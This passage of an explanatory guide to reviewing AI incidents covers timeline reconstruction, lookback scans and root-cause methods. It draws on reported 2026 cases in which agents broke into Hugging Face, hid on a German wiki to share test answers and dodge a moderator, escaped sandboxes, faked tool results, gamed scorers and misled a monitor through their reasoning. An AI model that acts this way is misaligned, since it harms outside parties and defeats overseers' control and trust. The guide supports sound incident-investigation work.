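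A fuller forensic timeline followed on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over as a staging post. The responders matched the actions in those logs with Hugging Face's platform records. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The true total may be higher, because the timeline includes only the actions that the responders could recover.

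noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Date | Reconstructed actions |
| --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. METR counted messages on the agents' board and also found a peak that day. This agreement is good evidence of the peak because the two counts come from different machines in different companies. METR and OpenAI also agree closely on the main steps of the attack, but both worked from OpenAI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that those data are complete.

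The durations also agree once we account for their different starting points. The forensic timeline covers four and a half days. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. The last action on Hugging Face's list came two days and ten hours after the time OpenAI gives for the first release of confidential data.

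Shared identifiers linked the two inquiries: the two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, the name of OpenAI's package server, and an account on an outside storage service that both companies had come across. OpenAI considered a common incident possible because of the credentials, and the other two matches strengthened the case. Comparing times could not have linked the inquiries so quickly, because the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the last known action against Hugging Face.

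### Where the accounts differ

The public accounts changed as evidence came in, and some still conflict. An early Tom's Hardware article, *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, citing Reuters, dated the start of the incident to around 9 July. Later accounts put it almost three months earlier.

| Question | One account | Another account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did agents first write a file to the package server? | 8 May (Willison, from OpenAI's talk) | 20 April (OpenAI's table) |
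| When did OpenAI first contact Hugging Face? | 16 July (Willison, from OpenAI's talk) | 17 July (OpenAI's report) |
| When did the board on the rebuilt server start? | 8 July, 16:01 (OpenAI) | 8 July, about 23:00 (METR) |
| How many credentials did the agent find on 10 July? | 14 (OpenAI) | 2 working ones (METR) |
| What did the agents want from Hugging Face? | Test solutions (Schneier, quoting Hugging Face) | Mainly clues to how the test was scored (METR) |

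Time zones might explain the different dates for first contact. A message sent from San Francisco after 17:00 on 16 July would be dated 17 July in UTC, though neither source gives an hour. The two starting times for the message board may refer to different events. METR found that the agent behind the main board used a folder name as a message about seven hours after discovering that it could create folders on the server. That puts the discovery at about 16:00, so OpenAI's entry for 16:01 may refer to a test folder. METR also knows of a smaller board that other agents were using by 17:00. The difference between the two counts of credentials remains unexplained.

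OpenAI handled some of its revisions well. OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". In an update dated 28 July, OpenAI explained that this was a research prototype never meant for release. It kept the original wording below the update, so readers can see both what it first announced and when it clarified the point. Hugging Face also changed its account, according to Dubach, who describes an edit that replaced strong wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. Schneier quotes a summary with the cautious wording, in which the names and files of five datasets "suggest a connection" to the test.

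METR published a history of the changes to its report. On the first of three visits to OpenAI, its researchers had about 80 transcripts. Their next set of about 285 turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity, and they expanded and revised the report after receiving about 1,300. For most of that time, they thought "PHASEONE", a word common on the message board, was a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. A reviewer working from only the first batch could have built a false timeline around that supposed phase.

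### Rebuilding events from a wiki's edit history

Outsiders sometimes have to build a timeline without internal records. In August 2026, two researchers searching the open web found thousands of strange edits on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Agents had been using the site to swap test answers and ways around their restrictions. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that no monitoring system had led the researchers there.

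A wiki is a good witness to timing because it normally stores each edit with its text, its time and the name of the account. From this history the researchers, who belong to a group called the Nightingale collective, could reconstruct the activity almost day by day. tbreak reports that they found a first, failed attempt to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and a first success on 24 May. Willison gives the later dates:

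- 2 June: a human moderator notices the posts and starts cleaning up.
- 16 June: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the following week.
- 19 June: agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and make backup copies that sort last.
- 22 June: activity falls to zero.
- 1–2 July: a final burst of edits on another topic.

The moderator's case shows why the timeline needs a separate column for what each person knew. The moderator had the best view of the activity but took the posts for spam and had no reason to suspect an AI laboratory. Business Today (2026) reports that deleting the posts took at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks.

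The edit history provided weaker evidence of who ran the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The researchers also found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site from sources tied to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, which set off a dispute about disclosure, and its statement did not say when it learned of the activity. A careful timeline would therefore list OpenAI's involvement as inferred until it was confirmed in September 2026, and the shutdown on 22 June as still inferred.

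Accounts of the wiki incident also differ on its size and length. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages posted under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. The lengths are consistent if Nolan counts from the failed attempt (52 days to 2 July) and Ars Technica counts from the first success (39 days). The totals may differ because Nolan counts edits and Ars Technica counts messages, but this is unclear from the reports.

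The wiki also complicates the chronology of the Hugging Face incident. The first successful edit came on 24 May, two days before both the outside access of 26 May and the earliest confirmed file that, by OpenAI's list, agents wrote to an external platform. OpenAI's list covers events connected with Hugging Face, so it need not include the wiki. But a reviewer tracing when OpenAI's agents first wrote to any external site without permission would have to start no later than 24 May. Even that date may turn out to be too late, because by 10 September volunteers were finding further sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

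## Searching past records for further cases

A lookback scan is a search of past records for other cases of a newly discovered failure. The volunteers who kept finding new sites after the German wiki were doing one by hand. One confirmed case is reason enough to start a scan, because the first case people notice is rarely the first that happened. At the refund shop, the older cases changed the diagnosis by showing that the edit had made an existing fault worse.

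A company can't rely on the injured parties to come forward, either. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began the search on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, not because of an alert of its own.

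### How a scan works

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and using a model to read them all is expensive, so a scan narrows them down in steps.

The reviewer first defines the failure, preferably by something that leaves a record. "The agent paid a refund more than 30 days after delivery" is easy to check against a ledger, while "the agent behaved recklessly" requires the reviewer to judge every run. The definition usually improves once the first cases are found. METR's early sweep for deception in the Hugging Face transcripts missed all of the falsified tool results. After other analysis found some examples, the researchers wrote a sweep specifically for tampering, which led them to many more.

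The next step is a broad filter that takes little compute, such as a text search for web addresses. It should let through more records than needed, because later steps can remove false alarms but cannot recover cases the filter dropped. Sometimes a simple count is enough. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the German wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents left roughly 17,000 posts there. A weekly count of edits would have revealed the surge without anyone reading a post.

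A model then reads the records that pass the filter, compares each with the definition and marks the relevant passage. People check the cases the model flags and decide which are real.

### Anthropic's searches

The July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 searched, and four of the six were against the same organisation.

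The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Scanning these runs revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It took place three months before the earliest incident known until then.

Anthropic blames the gap on its method. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of applying one fixed check to every record. The choice of records was also unreliable, because the search covered runs that staff believed could have reached the internet, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which tests were sealed off. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about the open connection, so similar mistakes could have left other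 affected runs out of the search.

The next search relied much less on that belief. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, as well as reinforcement learning runs, logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or greater severity.

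That wording does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic does not say how many there were. A developer's records may also omit tests run by others. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers found further attempts to compromise other parties' systems, some of which succeeded. One tester, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has left the institute's case for a separate assessment.

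### How much a scan can miss

A scan's accuracy can be measured by its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, and its precision, the share of its flagged cases that are true. When METR scanned for agents that had considered alerting a human, three to six of the ten hits were genuine, so the scan's precision was between 30% and 60%. METR also took 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and searched an early batch of transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found three, and OpenAI later found six by searching the same batch more thoroughly. If those six include METR's three, the recall of METR's search was at most 50%.

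When a scan has two stages, its overall recall is the product of the recall of each stage. Suppose Anthropic's 481 million transcripts had contained 100 true cases, the filter passed 95 of them, and the reading model recognised 80% of those. The scan would find 76 cases (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76), and improving the reading model could not recover the five that the filter dropped.

The lower the model's precision, the more false alarms people have to check. If the model also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, there would be about 9,200 false alarms alongside the 76 real cases, a precision of 0.8%. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 770 hours. A tired team will be tempted to make the model stricter, which lowers recall.

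#### Estimating recall with known cases

Nobody knows in advance how many true cases an archive holds, so a reviewer has to estimate recall. One method, called seeding, is to plant known cases in a copy of the records, run the whole scan and count how many it finds. If the scan finds 54 of 60 planted cases, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. If it also finds 18 real cases, the best estimate of the true total is 20 (18 ÷ 0.9), which suggests that it missed about two. The planted cases must go in before the first filter, or they will test only the reading model. They must also be as varied and subtle as real cases, because a scan that finds 60 obvious cases may still miss subtle ones.

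Anthropic's wide scan included a small test of this kind, because the four known incidents were among the records. The scan found all four, which is encouraging, but a scan with a recall of only 47% would find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four were also alike, since they all came from hacking tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan.

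Still, finding nothing new is informative even if recall was modest. If there were five further cases, a scan with 50% recall would miss all of them only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This assumes that the scan misses each case independently. That assumption can fail, as it did in the July search, which missed a whole set of transcripts at once.

#### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers can also check the filter by closely reading a random sample of the records it rejected. If they find no cases in n records, they can be 95% confident that the rate of cases among the rejected records is below 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the chance that n records contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

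For 3,000 clean transcripts, the upper limit on the rate of cases is one in 1,000. Anthropic's filter set aside about 472 million transcripts, so a rate just under that limit would still allow almost 472,000 cases among them. Someone would have to read about 14 million clean transcripts to bring the limit down to 100 cases, which is more than Claude read in the second stage. These limits also hold only if the reader never misses a case. If the reader recognises only 80% of cases, the limit for 3,000 transcripts rises to one in 800.

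Random samples are therefore weak evidence against rare failures. A sample of 3,000 from the runs that Anthropic searched in July would have missed all six bad runs 88% of the time. Random samples work much better for questions about large shares, such as whether a set of records is nearly complete. When METR sampled 100 messages to test its final set of transcripts, it traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, linked six more to an agent in the set, and could not place the last one. One miss in 100 means, at 95% confidence, that at most about 4.7% of messages came from agents outside the set. This is accurate enough to reconstruct the general course of an attack.

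### Counts, trends and tens of thousands of episodes

A lookback can also measure whether a behaviour was becoming more common. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It reports that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training run for the research model that drove the attack, the model also increasingly probed infrastructure outside its tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant in one such run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply, which a scan would have missed if it counted messages without grading their severity.

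OpenAI says that hindsight improved its recall but gives no figure. Missed cases distort a trend less than an absolute rate, because a classifier that misses the same share of cases throughout will still show a rise. Anthropic trusts its AI graders more for comparisons between conditions than for single rates, for a similar reason. However, how a model writes can change during training. If later versions describe their cheating more openly, a classifier applied to their reasoning will flag more cases even if they cheat no more often.

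More cases came out in September. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes six reports that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September, all from training or evaluation. In one, an agent that wanted a browser citation put files online without first getting the user's permission. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked.

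The total covers successful and unsuccessful attempts to get past restrictions, both in tests and in the real world. Some attempts occurred in tests where the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies run so many tests that even a low rate produces a large count. Mills cites adversarial tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of runs, although the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

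Anthropic's four incidents and Mills's tens of thousands are compatible because Anthropic counted only break-ins to real systems and anything as serious, while Mills's sources counted a much wider range of behaviour at more than one company. Mills doesn't give the total number of records searched, so the count doesn't show how common the behaviour is or whether it is becoming more common.

### When AI systems do the reading

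METR's researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises to work through more than a thousand very long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable" and expects that some of their errors remain in its findings. It thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

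The errors that METR caught suggest which checks are worth the effort.

| Error in METR's investigation | Check that could catch it |
| --- | --- |
| An agent preparing a chart left out a large amount of data | A simple program compares the number of records read with the number in the archive |
| An agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts | Every claim must point to an exact passage, which a person then opens |
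| An agent's summary failed to make clear that a disguised attack was malicious | A person reads the original for every serious case and for some mild ones |
| The deception sweep missed falsified tool results | Planted cases show what the sweep overlooks |

A second opinion from the same model may not help. When METR asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent about the disguised attack, the agent replied that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that its reading agents lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. A model from another developer would be a more independent second reader.

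The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead the model that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. The monitor accepted this claim and flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in another of the incidents, where the monitor caught the attack only because the attacking model had recognised in its reasoning that it was doing harm. It is therefore safer to have a model read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and to send the transcript to a person if either reading raises a flag.

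Reviewers also need to read some of the records the model did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones measures precision but not recall. Anthropic's staff read through flagged outputs but could not check every classifier's results by hand. If the refund shop had a model read 11,200 old conversations and it flagged 40, a person could check all 40 in an afternoon. Reading 300 of the rest and finding no late refunds would suggest that the model had missed late refunds in at most about 1% of the unflagged conversations, which could still be more than 100.

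## Separating technical, process and systemic causes

A lookback scan shows how often a failure happened but not what allowed it. The causes usually lie at three levels. A technical cause is a fault in the model or in its training, software, configuration or infrastructure. A process cause is a fault in how people tested, released, monitored, escalated or responded. A systemic cause is a lasting condition of an organisation or industry, such as unclear ownership, that makes such faults likely.

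At the refund shop, the payment tool's missing date check was a technical cause. The unanswered message about the kettle pointed to a process cause, and the shop's prioritizing of reply speed over refund accuracy was a systemic cause.

### Methods for finding causes

#### Five whys

The reviewer states the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why about each answer, for about five rounds. This produces a single chain of causes that ends in something to fix. For the refund agent, the reviewer might find that the shop paid late refunds because the agent didn't look up delivery dates. The agent didn't look them up because its instructions no longer included that step. The step was missing because the product team had shortened the instructions, and the team had shortened them because customers disliked long replies.

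Every link is true, but the chain misses the payment tool and the chat channel. A payments engineer who started from the same problem would probably have looked at the tool first. The result depends on who answers, and the method works best when the reviewer follows several answers at each step.

tianpan.co's *The AI Incident Postmortem Nobody Writes* (2026) argues that five whys works for a database timeout but fails when a language model gives a wrong answer, because the right next question is not obvious. An engineer can look up why a database timed out, but needs an experiment to find out why the agent claimed that an order was within 30 days.

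#### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards through the conditions that could produce it. It joins conditions with an "and" gate if all of them must hold, or an "or" gate if any one is enough. Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), and Boeing began using them for civil aircraft in 1966. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies the method to a medical AI system, starting from a patient who receives the wrong treatment.

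The refund tree fits on one line:

late refund = late request AND (missing instruction OR lookup skipped despite the instruction) AND no date check in the payment tool

The useful output is the list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of conditions that produces the failure and would no longer do so if any one of them were absent. This tree has two:

- late request, missing instruction, no date check
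- late request, lookup skipped despite the instruction, no date check

Restoring the instruction prevents only the first combination of causes. The second had already produced 56 late refunds in the eight weeks before the edit. Adding a date check to the tool prevents both, which is a good reason to do that before fixing the wording.

The fault tree treats each condition as either present or absent. This suits a valve better than a model, whose behavior can vary between runs. In the reviewer's experiment, the agent tried to pay in 41% of runs without the instruction and 3% with it. An analyst can add such probabilities to the tree but has to measure them first. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* adds that fault trees become unwieldy for large systems and can hardly represent time. The limitation on time matters for the Hugging Face incident, in which agents left notes that other agents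 found later.

In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) tried to apply fault trees to AI incidents at scale. He used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, hoping to combine the results and see which causes recur across many incidents. He now leads an AI incident tracker, hosted by the MIT AI Risk Repository, that uses a language model to list possible causes for each entry in the AI Incident Database.

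Such a list can suggest where to look, but it can't establish a cause, because the model's only evidence is the public reports. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) found that human experts face the same limit. Outsiders nearly always know what a failed system was for and can often learn what technology it used, but they seldom know exactly why it failed. Their scheme therefore marks each label as "known" or "potential". Causes that a language model infers from a news story belong under "potential".

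#### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning from safety science* that some holes are active failures, such as an operator's slip, while others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or time pressure, that may go unnoticed for years. A reviewer using this model lists the defences that should have stopped the incident and records why each one didn't, including the conditions that weakened it.

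The picture of layered defenses can make the layers look more independent than they are. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Adding a 1% chance of a shared fault that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator password, raises the combined rate to about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

Persistent agents weaken the model further because they look for holes. If 1,200 agents each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰).

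#### CAST

In the *STPA Handbook*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson explains that accidents can arise from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Her accident analysis method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), accounts for such accidents by treating safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback, and decides what to do next based on its picture of that process. If the feedback is missing or the picture is wrong, a sensible controller can make a dangerous decision.

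CAST has five steps:

1. Record the loss, the hazard behind it, the safety requirement that the system did not meet, and the main events.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. For each controller, establish its safety responsibility, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable.
4. Look for flaws in the whole structure, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
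5. Recommend changes.

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies these steps to a health system that used a model to choose patients for an extra care programme. Patients above the 97th percentile of the model's risk score entered automatically, and doctors evaluated those above the 55th. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the model to predict future costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need.

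An inquiry limited to the model would have recommended a better measure of need. Walsh and Schulker also suggest one, the number of active chronic conditions, but they examined the people around the model as well. The engineers knew little about the medical and social context. Administrators approved a model they could not inspect, and neither group got feedback on how it performed in use. Doctors trusted the scores and showed a similar bias in their own referrals, so giving them the final decision might not have helped.

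In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Google engineer Ruben Barroso (2026) compares CAST with ordinary root-cause analysis on a non-AI incident. Google Maps had imported a US Census dataset that changed "Indianapolis" to "Indianapolis city (balance)". The ordinary analysis found two root causes: the evaluation tool could not detect wrong names, and the import policy did not specify which states to sample. The CAST analysis also explained why people had accepted those weaknesses. The import team believed its policy would catch any problem because errors in earlier datasets had been spread evenly. The rollback was slow because nobody knew the scale of the problem and responsibility was split between two teams.

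Barroso objects to event chains because analysts choose the events. They tend to stop at an event that is familiar, fixable or politically convenient, and they leave out conditions that are not events, such as management priorities. Ebert and colleagues likewise argue that "what you look for is what you find", whichever method analysts use.

CAST's main weakness is the time and knowledge it requires. Wong (2021) found in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* that shortages of both hindered its use in healthcare. CAST also depends on people explaining their decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to use. A team could reasonably use a short fault tree for most incidents and keep CAST for the serious or puzzling ones.

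### A test for each kind of cause

These methods produce more conditions than anyone can fix, so the reviewer has to sort them, first setting aside any that were not contributing factors. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter, does this with counterfactual questions about what would have happened without each condition.

A contributing factor is technical if changing the system would remove it. It is a process factor if changing what people do at a particular step would remove it. It is systemic if it would still produce a different incident after all those repairs were complete. The refund shop's focus on reply speed is systemic by this test. Even with the date check in place, the product team might cut an instruction about delivery promises, and nobody would be measuring whether the promises were accurate.

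An imaginative reviewer can make almost any cause pass the systemic test, and "poor culture" will always pass. Reviewers should therefore have to describe in some detail the next incident the cause could lead to, or point to one it has already led to.

The table applies the test to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, using the facts in OpenAI's technical report.

| Kind | Cause | Result of the test | Evidence and doubts |
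| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Many agents shared one login to the package server | Separate, limited logins would remove it | OpenAI withdrew the login by 6 July, and agents reached the internet again within two days |
| Technical | Agents could reach a package server that could reach the internet | Isolating or replacing the server would remove it | This was the agents' main way out |
| Technical | Some tasks could not be solved as intended | Repairing or dropping the tasks would remove it | No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, though some may be solvable |
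| Technical | Training had rewarded some forbidden shortcuts | Changing the training should reduce it | OpenAI found cheats that had earned rewards |
| Process | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | A rule to pause until someone explains the activity would change this step | OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons |
| Process | One team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders of incident response did not know about it in early July | A duty to report such findings to a named person would change this step | OpenAI does not describe what the team did next |
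| Systemic | Research work ran outside production monitoring | Agents could misuse a different research tool without anyone noticing | They had already misused one in May |
| Systemic | Misbehaviour that was not yet a security breach had no agreed category or owner | The next strange behaviour could also fall between teams | OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit its incident categories |

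The repair of 6 July was an unplanned test of whether the shared login alone explained the problem. The login was a contributing factor, but removing it was not enough to solve the problem. This doesn't prove that the deeper cause was systemic, because the package server still had other technical weaknesses.

Better evidence comes from an episode on 26 May. OpenAI gave some research runs limited internet access through a separate service called WebCache. Agents in one of these runs found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to set up their own internet relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Repairing the package server would not have prevented the May episode, but monitoring all research work might have caught both incidents.

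The unsolved tasks are harder to classify because each broken task is a technical cause, but the reason new ones keep appearing looks systemic. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI could remove all 198, but it reports that faulty infrastructure and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task has an intended solution. The spreadsheet task of 8 May was one example.

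A CAST review of the 27 June advice would require more information than the public record contains. The reviewer would need to know what the on-call staff thought the agents could reach, whether the staff had authority to stop the test, and what they expected to happen if they raised a false alarm. If they lacked the authority to stop the test, training them to recognise danger would achieve little.

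### Anthropic and its evaluation partner

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but Claude did not have to, because Anthropic's hacking tests had an open internet connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access but did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information. In one test, the invented target company had the same name as a real website.

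Those were technical causes. The process causes were checks that, as Anthropic acknowledges, both companies missed. Either could have tested the connection before the first run, watched the logs live, or read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Even a simple program that tried to open an outside web page from the test machine would have exposed the fault.

The systemic cause is probably that two companies shared a safety boundary and each could assume the other had secured it, but Anthropic does not explain the misunderstanding in enough detail to confirm this. Closing the connection would fix Irregular's tests but not the next supplier's, so Anthropic also plans more rigorous checks on its vendors. OpenAI staff saw the warning signs but the response was too weak, whereas nobody noticed the problem at Anthropic for months.

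In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but in September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Both descriptions can be correct, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models carried them out. A reviewer who had to choose a single root cause would leave out one of these causes.

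### Whether complex failures have a root cause

Many safety researchers reject the idea of a root cause. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, argues that accidents result from multiple factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". The physician Richard Cook, who studied failures in medicine, and John Allspaw take a similar view. If removing any one of five conditions would have prevented an accident, the choice of which one to call the root cause depends more on the investigator than on the accident.

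No one can fix every cause, so a review must choose which to pursue. Human Reliability, a safety consultancy, illustrates this choice in *Beyond "root cause"* (2026) with a 2016 chemical release in Atchison, Kansas. A road tanker was connected to the wrong point, and the release affected 11,000 people. Other conditions lay behind that slip, including emergency respirators locked away because of a shift change. The consultancy advises that a review need not reach the deepest causes every time, but that deeper causes offer more ways to intervene and longer-lasting fixes.

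The two positions are compatible if "root cause" doesn't mean "the real reason". Dekker's argument is about explaining a past accident, where all the necessary conditions count equally. Some of those conditions matter more than others when choosing repairs, because repairs are meant to prevent future accidents. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* reserves "root cause" for causes that threaten future safety, rather than those that explain one incident. By that standard, the shop's missing date check matters more than the deleted sentence because it appears in both cut sets.

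According to the forum essay *Hazardous states and accidents*, an accident requires both a hazardous state of the system and unfavourable conditions around it. A designer often can't control the conditions, so it makes sense to work on the hazardous state. For example, a company can't rule out that an agent will try to leave its container, but it can make sure that no server the agent can reach leads outside.

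Dekker's formula is also too strict for AI agents. "Each necessary" implies that removing any one factor would have prevented the accident, but persistent agents can find a substitute for it, as they did after 6 July. So a contributing factor only has to make the incident more likely, more severe or harder to catch.

### Hindsight bias

People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. For example, the 27 June advice looks like an obvious mistake to someone who knows that Hugging Face lost data two weeks later. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter in *Behind Human Error*, a book Cook and Dekker co-wrote, observes that investigators of large complex systems typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents to human error. That figure may reflect how investigators assign causes as much as how operators behave.

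Warning signs are also common before incidents. *Insight from Hindsight* (2025), a paper on industrial safety, notes that someone in the organisation has often seen similar events before, perhaps so often that they seemed normal. A missed signal in the records is therefore weak evidence that a reasonable person would have acted on it.

Reviewers can judge the decision more fairly by comparing the signal with others like it. Letting the test run would have been understandable if the on-call staff had handled 200 network-scan alerts that month and 199 had been harmless, but harder to defend if they had handled only three. OpenAI does not publish how many they handled. A reviewer could also give ten responders the evidence available on 27 June, without the outcome, and ask what they would do. If eight would let the test continue, replacing the person who gave the advice would change little.

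Some criticism is still fair after this correction. On 27 June the responders already knew that agents were using the package server as a route into the network. They did not need to know about Hugging Face to see that the agents had crossed a boundary, even if the harm was hard to foresee.

### Blame and accountability

Blame often benefits the people who assign it. Reason (1997) describes "blame and train" as a familiar reaction that reduces anxiety, because managers can be seen to act, but may not make a system more resistant to accidents. Blame also discourages the candid testimony that a review depends on.

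But Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and a promise to learn from the incident can't make up for its losses. Also, if a blameless review describes every decision as an understandable response to circumstances, the executives who set those circumstances may never have to answer for them.

One solution is to separate the two jobs, as aviation does. A company can keep its safety review blameless, with exceptions for deliberate harm or concealment. It can still publish, without naming employees, which role made each decision, what that person knew and who had the authority to overrule it.

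An organisation can also be held accountable. Anthropic acknowledged that many factors had contributed, including missed checks by Irregular, but wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Customers and regulators can then hold the company to its commitments, and the company is not tempted to wait for a supplier to act first.

### Is OpenAI treating a deep problem as a routine one?

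The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI understands it has a problem but considers it "mostly prosaic", meaning a matter of ordinary security and engineering. He also complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially no verbatim reasoning from either the models or the employees.

OpenAI's framing supports him. It describes the incident as an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. The exact combination may have been unusual, but by OpenAI's own account none of these was rare in its research environment. Many of the test tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

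METR's evidence is also hard to explain by a badly configured server alone. Its investigators found that within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they then spent days on coordinated efforts to make the scorer accept it.

OpenAI's planned repairs are evidence against the charge, because they go well beyond the server to include changes in training, audits of models that it never intends to release, and clearer authority to stop a test. OpenAI also has some evidence that the setting mattered. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and harness of a commercial product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100. A reduction that large makes better instructions worthwhile, but the experiments don't show how the same models would behave in research runs without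 them.

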